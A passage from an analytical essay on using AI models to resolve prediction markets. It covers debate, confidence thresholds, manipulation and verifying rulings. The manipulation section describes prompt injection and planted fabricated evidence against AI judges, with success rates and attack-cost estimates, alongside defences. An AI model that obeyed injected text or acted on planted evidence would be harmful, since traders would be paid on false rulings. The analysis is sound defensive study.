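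Most of the loss of accuracy occurred before the debate began. Subtracting the revisions from the final scores shows that each model was right only about 75 or 76 percent of the time in the first round, before it received the others' reasoning. The three models agreed on a wrong answer 198 times in that round, compared with 114 times in the voting experiment. Kota describes the two setups as identical, but the prompts in the paper's appendix differ. The debate version told the models to rule "based only on the evidence provided" and asked for detailed step-by-step reasoning. This may have made them more reluctant to answer Yes without explicit confirmation, as in the Medicaid case. The paper doesn't report enough to test that explanation, but whatever the cause, it must have affected all three models before they exchanged arguments.

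Kota's result therefore suggests that this form of debate has almost no effect, perhaps because the second prompt told models to change their answer only if they found a specific error. The result is only weak evidence that debate is harmful.

### Where debate has helped

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from debate between models. They model each participant as holding a belief about every possible answer and adding weight to the answers its peers give. If each participant has a 60 percent chance of giving the right answer, about 60 percent of the answers it receives will be right, so its belief in the right answer stays at 60 percent on average, though it may rise or fall in any one debate. This result assumes that participants count answers without judging the quality of the arguments. Debate could help if they were better at recognizing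 good arguments than at producing them.

The same paper's experiments fit the theory. Across seven tests, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 72.1 percent alone. Five copies reached 76.9 percent by voting and at most 73.8 percent after debating. Voting helped more than it did in Kota's study because copies of a small model often make random slips, especially in arithmetic, which a majority vote can correct.

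Whether debate helps also depends on the type of question. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had ten different groups of small models vote before and after a debate. All ten groups did worse after the debate on commonsense questions, but six did better on school mathematics, where a model can check an argument line by line.

The closest counterexample to Kota's result comes from forecasting. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament and let each model revise its forecast after reading the others'. This improved the group's score by about 4 percent when the three models had the same background information. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The gain is small and would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance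 after correcting for the four setups tested. A forecaster can also respond to a fair objection by moving from 70 to 60 percent, while a resolver has to keep its answer or reverse it.

Debate has a better record when two advocates argue before a judge who takes no part. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 after questioning two AI advisers who argued opposite sides and cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy fell slightly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read debates about unfamiliar technologies. The initial score was low because the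 researchers had arranged for about half of these people to start with a false belief about the topic. The final score is still not far above guessing.

When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the drop could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges showed no significant gain. In panels without a mix of judges, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one, which supports Kota's account of how debate can go wrong. The opposite happened in mixed panels.

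In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticize it and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and had no effect in the other two. Two conditions may explain the difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Nearly all of the gain came from the first criticism, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

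Kota's three models met neither condition well. They were about equally accurate and had the same ten articles, so none of them could supply a missing fact. A more promising design would give a critic its own search tool and ask it to find evidence against the proposed ruling. The judge could then open and check that evidence. Such a search might have found Glen Powell's appearance. The critic would help less with a question of interpretation, such as whether Zelensky wore a suit, because no fact would be missing.

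Nobody appears to have used stronger models to repeat Kota's comparison. The published code has options for replacing two of the three original models with Claude and Gemini, but the paper gives no results for either.

### Settling only the clear cases

A platform doesn't have to let AI rule on everything. Under selective resolution, the system settles the cases it is most likely to get right and passes the others to a person. Kota sorted the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above 0.91, the median for the whole set:

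| Models' answers | Average confidence | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split | High | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split | Low | 165 | 58.18% |

If the system settled only the unanimous, high-confidence cases, it would make 12 errors in 563 rulings and leave the other 626 questions unsettled. Its error rate of 2.1 percent would be about seven times the rate UMA reports for its whitelisted human proposers, who handled different questions. Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.7 percent, or somewhat outside that range because many questions come from the same market.

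Settling every unanimous case would cover 82 percent of the questions, but accuracy would fall to 88.34 percent. Averages like this can hide how poor the additional rulings are. Kota ranks all the questions by agreement and confidence and reports 97.47 percent accuracy for the top half and 90.12 percent for the top three-quarters, so accuracy on the quarter added between those two points must be only about 75 percent. An operator who wants to automate more cases should look at that last figure, because it covers the rulings that would no longer go to a person.

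Kota also required each model to answer Yes or No, even when the evidence was plainly inadequate. One question asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the start of 2026. The index did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered No. Kota proposes letting models report that the evidence is insufficient, and sending questions about prices to a data feed. An option to decline to answer would matter even more in disputes on Polymarket, where "too early" is the most common result of a vote.

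### Will the threshold hold for new disputes?

In Kota's data, stated confidence helped identify likely errors only when the models were unanimous. In those cases, it separated a group with a 2 percent error rate from one with a 25 percent error rate. This makes it useful for ranking cases, but a stated confidence of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95 percent chance of being right. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites earlier research showing that language models are overconfident when they act as judges. The human judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues were also overconfident, most of all when they reported a confidence above 80 percent.

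A model can be consistently wrong, as tests by Wen and colleagues suggest, so asking it the same question again can't replace a good confidence measure. A better solution is to learn from past cases how reliable verdicts are at a given level of confidence. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) compares this approach with taking GPT-4's stated confidence at face value. Under the face-value approach, a system with a target of 90 percent agreement with people accepts any verdict with a stated confidence of at least 90 percent. The learned measure met such targets more reliably on all four data sets tested.

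Kota chose the threshold of 0.91 and measured its accuracy on the same questions. Because 0.91 is the median, not the value that gave the best result, reusing the questions probably doesn't exaggerate the accuracy much. But the threshold may not carry over to another model, or to a new version of the same one. Nearly every case would pass if a model usually reported 0.95, and almost none might pass if it usually reported values below 0.91.

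*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a more rigorous procedure. The operator sets a maximum error rate, tests possible thresholds on cases with known answers, and accepts a threshold only if a statistical upper limit on its error rate is below the maximum. Given Kota's 12 errors in 563 cases, an operator could promise with 95 percent confidence an error rate of at most 3.5 percent, but not 2 percent. To promise less than 1 percent, an operator would need about 300 accepted cases with no errors. The published method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, so it doesn't yet cover models that return only text.

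Such guarantees assume that new cases resemble the old ones, and disputed markets don't resemble the ordinary ones that make up nearly all of a random sample. An operator could calibrate on disputed markets alone, but there are few of them. If a system accepted 47 percent of the 259 disputed markets that Wen and colleagues studied and got every one right, that would prove only that its error rate was below about 2.4 percent. The proof would also rely on official outcomes, which may be wrong.

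*SHIFT-JEV* sets a separate threshold for each known type of case and uses a stricter one when a case looks unfamiliar. A resolver built this way could have different thresholds for sports and politics, and send every disputed market to a person until the resolver had a long enough record. *SHIFT-JEV* also cites a finding that cheap decision models and expensive AI judges fail on the same items. Passing a hard case to a more powerful model may therefore cost more without correcting the error.

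### When is a human check worth the cost?

Kota cites a rule from research on when machines should defer to people, under which the model hands over a case if the person is more likely to be right. The rule doesn't account for the cost of the person's time, which a platform has to weigh against the harm a wrong ruling would do.

Suppose a human check costs $4, the top of the range that Liu and colleagues assume, and catches every error. Kota's unanimous, high-confidence rulings were wrong 2.1 percent of the time, so checking one is worth the cost if an error would send more than about $190 to the wrong traders. That threshold falls to about $16 for unanimous, low-confidence rulings and to less than $10 for split votes. If the human caught only half of the errors, all three thresholds would double.

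By this calculation, a person should review almost every market with substantial money in it, even when three models agree. The platform could then use the models' agreement and confidence to decide whether a case gets five minutes of review or several hours.

They would also miss errors that all the models share. In the Glen Powell case, the models agreed, and nothing in the ten articles suggested that anything was missing. A person who read only those articles would probably have ruled No as well. Someone who had watched the episode would have known that No was wrong, so a platform also needs to send a case to a person when someone outside the system objects, however confident the models are.

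## How can someone with money at stake manipulate an AI resolver?

A trader who is about to lose a bet can try to make an AI resolver give a false ruling, often without altering the model. The trader may be able to influence the market's wording, the choice of model and prompt, the sources, the text the model reads, its training data or the company that runs it. Some of these attacks cost a few dollars, while others would cost more than a trader could win in most markets.

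### The wording and the prompt

Whoever writes a market's criteria can tilt them before anyone trades. The writer has to guess how human resolvers will read an ambiguous phrase, but can test how a published model reads it by giving the model several versions of the question along with invented news reports. In the Strategy market, for example, the writer could have learned in advance whether the model applied the deadline to the sale or to its confirmation. Kota puts the cost of UMA's bot at half a cent per ruling, and at that rate a thousand such tests would cost $5.

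Only people who write markets, such as an exchange's staff or the users who create markets on Delphi, can do this. Other traders can run the same tests, but they would have to guess which unusual event the writer had in mind. A platform could forbid writers to bet on their own markets, but a friend could place the bet for them.

Under Hall's proposal, the market's creator also chooses the model and the prompt. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 review of attacks on models that grade or compare texts, reports that changing the prompt template alone shifted models' resistance to manipulation by up to 40 percentage points. A creator could therefore publish a weak prompt that looks reasonable. Traders could expose it by attacking both that prompt and a standard one and comparing the results, but few would bother for a small market. Hall recommends that platforms agree on standard combinations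 of model and prompt, mainly to keep trading from fragmenting, but this would also take the choice away from people who might bet.

### The edited map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine that Polymarket uses to settle bets on territory. Traders had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, a Russian advance into the town appeared on the map just before the market resolved, then disappeared from it.

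Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the edited map showed Russia in control of a key intersection, although nothing else indicated that Russian troops had reached it. Some late buyers stood to gain as much as 33,000 percent. That return implies a price of about 0.3 cents a share, so $1,000 would have become about $331,000 if enough shares had been for sale.

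On November 17, 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) acknowledged in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to its map on the night of November 15–16, Eastern time. It apologized but did not mention betting. The next day, it removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him. ISW did not confirm this, and none of these accounts shows that the person who edited the map had placed a bet or taken a bribe.

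The reports also give different times for the edit. 404 Media puts the false advance shortly before 10:48 UTC on November 15, which was early morning in Washington and many hours before the night ISW describes. Kyiv Post's *A War Turned Into a Global Casino* places the edit minutes before the bet was due to close, which fits ISW's account better.

Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21* reproduces the rules of a similar market with a deadline six days later. That market would resolve to Yes if the map showed any part of a named intersection in red by the deadline, even if Russia lost the ground afterwards. The rules excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map".

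If the earlier market had the same rules, an AI resolver checking the map that night would have found the intersection red and answered Yes, just as a person would. Both would have correctly read an authentic page from the source that the rules named. The exception for errors would have helped only someone who knew the shading was an error, and ISW did not say so until two days later. UMA's price check might have blocked a Yes at 0.3 cents, but only until other traders saw the map and bid the price up.

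A resolver that searched more widely might have noticed that nobody else was reporting a Russian advance. It would then have had to choose between the named source and the rest of the evidence. A person could have called ISW. Most AI resolvers can't, but they could pass the case to someone who can.

### Sensors, prices and threats

Any source that decides a market on its own, whether an AI or a sensor, is vulnerable to manipulation. Gensyn describes a market on the temperature in Paris in April 2026 that depended on a single airport sensor. The sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, and one trader won more than $21,000. The authorities are investigating whether somebody tampered with the sensor, perhaps using a hairdryer.

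An attacker can also manipulate the thing a source reports on, even if the source reports it accurately. In October 2022, an attacker drove up the price of a cryptocurrency called MANGO on a thinly traded market, borrowed against the inflated holdings and left with about $114 million. An AI resolver that checked the price at the time would have correctly reported the inflated price.

People who can't alter a source may pressure whoever runs it. Știrile ProTV's *„Abominabil”*, a Romanian account of a Guardian investigation, says that Polymarket bettors threatened an Israeli journalist to make him change an article about an Iranian attack. Other bettors complained to each other about the think tank ISW's map of Kostyantynivka, a Ukrainian town, and one decided to call ISW. More than $500,000 depended on whether the map would show Russia in control of the town's train station. Asking for a correction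 is legitimate, but an editor who gets such a call may not know that the caller has bet on the answer.

An insider may need little money to tamper with a source the resolver relies on, and mainly risks being fired or prosecuted. An outsider may need only physical access or a threat. Comparing the source with other sources, or with earlier copies of itself, is the most likely way to detect the tampering.

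### Text written for the model

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a source so that a language model treats it as an instruction. Anyone who can add text to a page the resolver will read can try this, for example by posting a comment. The text doesn't have to convince human readers, who may never notice it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In each scenario, an AI agent carried out a task, such as sorting email, while reading material that the participant partly controlled. To succeed, the participant generally had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to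 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even a 0.5 percent success rate gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 26 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success against the weakest model, and 459 against the strongest. At 10 cents each, 459 attempts would cost $46. In practice, some scenarios were much harder than others, and skilled participants seem to have had a disproportionate share of the successes. But successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas.

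A trader could make all of those attempts in private on a published model and put only the successful text online. The text might still fail if the resolver retrieved different pages when deciding the outcome. The competition also gave participants more information than most attackers have, and Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier or harder to fool.

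If an attack changes a ruling but leaves an ordinary-looking explanation, people who read the explanation won't notice the attack. To detect it, investigators would need a saved copy of everything the model read.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that edit files and install software through a computer's command line. Attacks succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs as judged by a language model, and in 15.4 percent as judged by fixed checks. The researchers then tried defences on cases chosen because attacks often succeeded in them. Stronger warnings in the model's instructions reduced the success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 percent, but made some models worse at their ordinary tasks. Separate models that screened for malicious text still let about 44 percent of attacks succeed. These agents did different work from a resolver, which mostly reads, but the results suggest that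 the model's instructions deserve more attention than an extra filter.

### False evidence

An attacker can also feed the model false evidence without changing its instructions. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two AI fact-checking systems, which resemble resolvers more closely than email assistants do. Both systems break a claim into smaller questions, look up evidence on each and reach a verdict. The researchers added fabricated evidence to the texts that each system searched and counted how often a correct verdict flipped to its opposite.

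When fabricated texts made up 1 percent of the collection, or about eight per claim, more than 40 percent of verdicts flipped. A filter that removed suspiciously similar texts brought this down to about a quarter. Checking for unnatural language didn't help much, because the fabricated texts read normally. Prompt injection, or planting commands, flipped fewer than 20 percent of verdicts in the same test, less than half as many as the fabricated texts did.

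A trader would find this harder, because they would have to get a page online and into the search results instead of putting text directly into the collection, as the researchers could. The main tests also used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, although the researchers report that the attack worked with other models. But a trader needs to change only one verdict, and an obscure market may have few genuine reports to compete with the trader's page.

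The fact-checkers' published explanations helped the attack by showing the researchers which evidence had been decisive, so they knew what to contradict. This raised the success rate by up to 12 percentage points when the researchers could plant only a few texts. A trader could learn the same thing by doing a trial run of a published resolver.

Using several models offers little protection against planted articles if the models share one search. In Kota's study, all three models received the same articles, so a planted one would have reached all of them. Kota also gave every source equal weight, and suggests ranking sources in future because a government data release should count for more than a speculative blog post.

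### Attacks on AI judges

Other researchers have attacked models that act as judges, usually in tasks where the model compares or grades answers, with widely varying results. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports that its best attack succeeded in 42.9 to 73.8 percent of trials, depending on the model. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, now old models, did 25 to 30 percentage points better than the open models. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) found that simple injections succeeded about 5 percent of the time and one more elaborate method 15 to 17 percent. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance depended heavily on the kind of task, which may help explain the spread.

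Defences have helped, but they don't stop every attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that individual filters missed a significant share of attacks, and that combining them stopped more but not all. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that a commercial judging service run by Alibaba resisted conventional attacks, but an attack combining two methods raised its average subscores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

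These figures probably overstate the risk to a resolver that reads many independent news reports. In most tests of AI judges, the attacker controls one of the texts being judged, while a trader might control one in ten of the articles the resolver reads. The figures are more relevant if traders can submit evidence themselves.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which traders submit evidence along with their bets. The market closes after a fixed number of submissions, then picks an outcome at random, with better odds for the outcome that more of the evidence supports. The paper proves that a trader gains little by withholding genuine evidence. If the market closes after 1,000 submissions, for example, holding back ten changes an outcome's share of the evidence by at most one percentage point. But the proof doesn't cover fabricated evidence, which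 an AI verifier has to catch. Other participants can post money to dispute the verifier's decisions.

No published study appears to have tested an attack on a system built to resolve prediction markets. Kota measured accuracy, and Wen and colleagues measured agreement and consistency, but neither planted anything in the sources. *SafeSearch* (2025) adds one unreliable website to the genuine results of an AI agent's first search, then lets the agent search further, after which it may discount that website. Researchers could adapt this method to a few hundred settled markets and measure how often one unreliable website changes who gets paid.

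### Training data and the operator

An attacker could also try to bias a model by publishing text that its developer will use for training. If the market fixes the model version in advance, the attacker has to do this before the developer trains that version, and so usually before the market exists. Targeting the outcome of one football match this way would be hard. A more plausible goal would be a lasting bias, such as relying too heavily on a particular website. The attack would be expensive and its result uncertain, and Hall considers it theoretical. It would also be hard to detect, although a comparison with models from other developers might reveal an unusual pattern of rulings.

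Employees of the resolver's operator have much easier options. They could change the prompt, remove an article from the search results or publish an answer that the model never gave. The companies that supply the model and the search results could do some of these things too. An outsider would only have to bribe one person with the right access, and an employee might also do it to win their own bet.

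An operator can cheat without falsifying anything. Some models change their answer from one run to the next, as GPT-4o often did in the tests by Wen and colleagues. If a model gives the false answer in one run out of five, an operator who runs it ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting that answer at least once. The operator could then publish that run and delete the others. To prevent this, the rules would have to set the number and timing of runs, and outsiders would need a way to check that the operator complied.

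### Can an AI judge be bribed?

Someone with money at stake can bribe the people who write the market, maintain its sources or run the AI system. Hall argues in a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* that an AI judge has no financial stake and "can't be bribed," which is true of the model itself. This avoids a problem with UMA, whose voters can bet on the markets they decide. Buying a majority of UMA's votes would have cost an estimated $10 million to $40 million in 2025, while paying someone to edit a web page the AI relies on could cost far less.

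Hall acknowledges that attackers could corrupt the AI's sources, but considers this costly and uncertain compared with "bribing an oracle or editing a map." The comparison doesn't work if the AI has to follow the map, because editing the map then corrupts its source. His argument is stronger for a market that depends on several major news organizations, and he recommends diverse sources for this reason.

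Publishing the model and prompt also lets traders look for questions that the model gets wrong. Gensyn, which is building its own AI oracle, acknowledges that language models make concentrated, learnable errors, which makes the models easy to attack in advance.

Such testing also weakens the protection that Gensyn expects from letting 95 percent of token holders overturn an AI that errs 5 percent of the time. An attacker who has tested the model can bet only on the five markets in 100 where it is wrong. The AI already makes the false ruling there, so the attacker needs only slightly more than 5 percent of the vote to keep it from being overturned. Gensyn suggests auditing a model's errors on past questions, paying people to report biases, and opening separate markets on what the AI will decide.

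Hall replies that traders can price in a model's faults. This is true of faults that are stable and well known, since everyone can study the same model. If the model always uses the date of an announcement instead of the date of the event, traders will soon learn this and adjust their bids.

It works less well for a planted text that only one trader knows about. Other traders can allow for the general risk, but not for the particular attack. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance of happening, the model is otherwise reliable, and traders see a 10 percent chance that somebody will turn a correct No into a Yes. The fair price of a Yes share is then

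0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

Anyone who sells at 28 cents gets fair compensation on average, but an attacker who buys at that price and succeeds still makes 72 cents a share. Equal access to the model also doesn't give traders equal skill at attacking it.

One flaw can affect every contract that uses the same model and prompt. In the competition, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so even a panel of different models could fail together. A majority token holder could also decide many markets, but would have to keep millions of dollars in tokens, while reusing a flaw costs almost nothing until somebody fixes it. If the contracts commit to an exact model version, the operator may not be able to fix the flaw before they settle.

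### How well would the defences work?

Using several sources should make an attack harder if the sources are independent. Three newspapers that reproduce ISW's map count as one source. The rules of the November 21 market on Myrnohrad named a second map, DeepStateMap, but only for use if ISW's map became unavailable. This backup did not protect against a false edit to ISW's map. If the rules had required both maps to agree, the attacker would have had to alter both.

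Such a rule would sometimes delay or block a correct payout, because honest mapmakers disagree about a moving front line. Some traders were already suspicious of an ISW map from October 29 that showed a Russian advance in the city of Kupiansk when two rival maps did not. The advance could have been another false edit, but ISW may have received different information. In the Paris case, a rule could keep the airport sensor as the main source but send the market to a person if nearby stations differed from it by more than a few degrees.

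Archived copies show when a page changed, which helps investigators find a suspicious edit. But a genuine advance also appears as a sudden change, so the copies don't show whether the edit was honest. Under the November 21 rules, an archived copy could even help the attacker by proving that the intersection had been red before the deadline.

Requiring the change to remain on the map for a day or two before the market resolves would fix this. The false advance at Myrnohrad was gone by the next morning, so a 24-hour wait would have caught it. Winners would get their money later, but they already wait several days when a market goes to a token vote.

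The Institute for the Study of War has since started labeling its map to show whether the day's edits are in progress or final. A resolver could accept only the final version, although an insider might be able to change the label too. The institute's *Fair Use and Attribution Policy* (2026) also forbids the use of its maps for "markets and speculative markets". Platforms that rely on such a source can't expect it to tighten its security to protect bettors.

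Developers can defend against prompt injection by separating evidence from instructions. They can mark outside text so that the model treats it as material to evaluate, or train the model to ignore commands in it. They can also have one component extract dates and quotations from the pages while another, which never sees the pages, applies the criteria. These methods don't stop a false report that contains no commands. The extractor would pass along the details of a fabricated article with a plausible date as fact. For a resolver, checking where a report came from may therefore be more valuable than blocking hidden instructions.

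Limiting the money that depends on a ruling reduces the reward for every kind of attack. Write *C* for the attacker's total cost, including the legal risk, *p* for the chance that the attack works, *G* for the gain on each contract and *n* for the number of contracts it affects. If the attack succeeds or fails on all of them together, it pays on average when

*n* × *p* × *G* > *C*

If tampering with a sensor costs $5,000 and works half the time, an attack on one contract is profitable on average once the gain exceeds $10,000, which is half of what the trader in Paris won. If the same attack affects 40 contracts, a gain above $250 on each is enough. A platform should therefore limit the total money that depends on each source and each model, as well as the amount in a single market. Traders can get around limits on individual traders by using several accounts or betting on another exchange,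 so a cap on the whole market is safer.

Such caps would be very low for markets that depend on one web page or sensor. For larger markets, a platform could require stronger sources, a longer wait, and a human review before paying out.

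## Can anyone check that the promised model gave the ruling?

A trader who loses a bet because of an AI's ruling will want to know whether the operator ran the promised model, with the promised prompt, on the evidence it claims to have used. Outsiders can check this in several ways if the model's weights are public, though the methods differ in cost and in whom outsiders have to trust. When a company keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own servers, outsiders mostly have to take its word.

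### Committing to the judge in advance

In January 2026, a16z crypto published Hall's proposal for using an AI model as a market's judge. Before trading opens, the market's creator would commit the model version, the prompt, and the sources the model may use to the blockchain. Traders who disliked these choices could stay out. After the event, the same model would receive the same prompt, and its answer would decide who gets paid.

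The commitment would mainly stop people from changing the rules during trading. In the Strategy market, a prompt fixed in advance would have kept Polymarket's late note from affecting the ruling, unless the prompt told the model to follow later clarifications.

Hall argues that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Committing to a model in advance makes its rulings only partly predictable. Traders can test the model on invented news reports, but not on the articles that journalists will write months later. Even if the model always gives the same answer to the same text, a small difference in wording could change the ruling in a close case.

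Hall would try the idea on low-stakes markets first. He would also leave people to decide which models to trust, when to change the defaults and what to do about an obviously wrong answer. His publisher, a16z crypto, has backed Gensyn, and the venture capital firm it belongs to, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in Kalshi. The firm stands to gain if traders come to trust AI rulings, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

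If a model's weights are public, the market's creator can run them through a hash function and record the resulting string, and anyone can later check that a downloaded copy produces the same string. For a closed model, outsiders have no weights to hash, so the blockchain stores only a name, and the provider decides what runs under that name. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers can't verify the model, its numerical precision, any hidden prompt or how much reasoning it did.

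### Why might the same model give a different answer?

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that a losing trader could run the committed model again with the same prompt and get the opposite answer. There would then be no more reason to treat one answer as official than the other.

One cause is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, or they can publish the starting number of the random sequence.

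The answer can still vary at temperature zero because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may change too.

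Bankless attributes variation in a model's answers to processors finishing their work in a varying order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this is rarely the reason. A server handles requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A ruling could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that some software contains operations whose order depends on timing, but Thinking Machines Lab says models don't normally need them to generate text.

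To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also varied the hardware in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four smaller models at temperature zero in 12 configurations that differed in the type of GPU (the processor that runs the model), the number of GPUs and the batch size. With the common 16-bit number format, the text from one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model differed between configurations on more than 90 percent of 500 math problems. With 32-bit numbers, which round less, the figure was 2.2 percent. The 32-bit format doubles memory use and running time.

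Outputs with different wording can still give the same answer. Both birthplaces in the Feynman test are correct, and on the 500 math problems the reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about one percentage point (one standard deviation) between configurations. More individual answers may have changed, since an answer that becomes correct offsets one that becomes wrong. On a harder set of 30 problems, accuracy varied by nine points, or nearly three questions. A resolver is presumably most likely to change its ruling in close cases, which are also the cases traders are most likely to dispute.

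An operator can make rulings more repeatable by taking a majority vote over many runs, even if individual runs differ. Suppose a model rules Yes in 60 percent of runs on a difficult case. Two single runs would disagree 48 percent of the time. If the rules call for a majority vote over 101 independent runs, the ruling will be Yes about 98 percent of the time, and a challenger who repeats the whole procedure will nearly always get the same result. At half a cent per run, Kota's figure for UMA's bot, the 101 runs cost about 50 cents. This also works with closed models, but only if the provider hasn't changed the model since the ruling.

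### Saving the evidence

Even a repeatable model can give different rulings if it reads different articles. News sites correct and delete pages, and a search engine may return different results a week later, so the search is the one part of a ruling that nobody can reliably repeat.

An operator can save the evidence instead. For each ruling, it would store the search terms, the list of results, and the full text of every page with its retrieval time, then publish a hash of the whole collection. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) includes such a hash in its design for checkable AI services. A challenger could get the files, confirm that they match the hash, and run the committed model on them.

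Rerunning the model to check a ruling is simplest when the model receives a fixed set of articles. If it runs its own searches, software can replay the saved results when it repeats a query. But one different token might change the query, and there would be no saved result for the new one. Exact repeatability therefore matters more for a model that searches than for one that only reads what it is given.

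A hash proves that nobody changed the file after the operator published the hash. It doesn't prove that the website ever displayed that text, so a dishonest operator could save a doctored page. To catch this, the rules could require two independent parties to fetch the same pages at about the same time and compare the article texts. If publishing whole newspaper articles would infringe copyright, the operator could publish only the hashes and give the files to people who challenge the ruling.

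### Running the model again

If the model's weights are public and the evidence was saved, the most direct check is to run the model again on the same evidence, as Gensyn intends for Delphi. Gensyn also sees fixing the weights and prompt before the market opens as a way to approximate neutrality, since nobody can then change either in response to the bets.

Exact repetition requires software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used such software, all 1,000 of its Feynman texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Alves and colleagues, who work for the company behind EigenAI, report a smaller slowdown, with their main calculation routines running at 95 to 98 percent of normal speed. They also report identical results from 10,000 runs on one type of GPU.

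None of EigenAI's results matched, however, when compared across two different types of GPU. The hashes being compared covered the model's internal scores as well as its text, and the scores differed by only about one part in ten million. The words may have matched much more often, and the rulings even more so. But a system that checks for exact equality needs everyone to use the same GPU type and software versions, so the market's rules would have to name them.

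Rerunning a ruling is cheap. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) ran a 32-billion-parameter model on a GPU that rents for $2.50 an hour. Processing 16,384 tokens, enough for about ten 1,000-word news articles, took 9.6 seconds, or less than a cent of computing time. Setting up the model takes longer, and the largest open models need several GPUs, but someone who has lost thousands of dollars could easily afford the rerun.

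A challenger who gets a different result still has to convince whoever controls the payout. In EigenAI's design, much as in UMA's, the operator puts up a guarantee and there is a period for challenges. After a challenge, committee members rerun the model and vote on whether their output is identical to the operator's. The operator loses the guarantee unless at least two-thirds vote that the outputs are identical.

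Write *c* for the chance that somebody challenges a false ruling and wins, *G* for what the operator gains if nobody does, and *S* for the guarantee. Cheating loses money on average when

*c* > *G* / (*G* + *S*)

An operator who could gain $1 million and has posted a $250,000 guarantee is deterred only if the chance of getting caught is above 80 percent. With a $9 million guarantee, 10 percent is enough. The guarantee therefore has to grow with the total bet on all the markets the operator could falsify at once.

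Committee members who commit more money have more voting power, so EigenAI has some of UMA's weaknesses. Members with just over a third of the vote could make an honest operator lose its guarantee, and members with two-thirds could approve a false ruling. But they vote on whether two outputs match, which is much harder to misrepresent than whether Zelensky wore a suit. EigenAI encrypts requests by default, but a prediction market would do better to publish them so that outsiders could also check the committee.

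### Finding the first differing step

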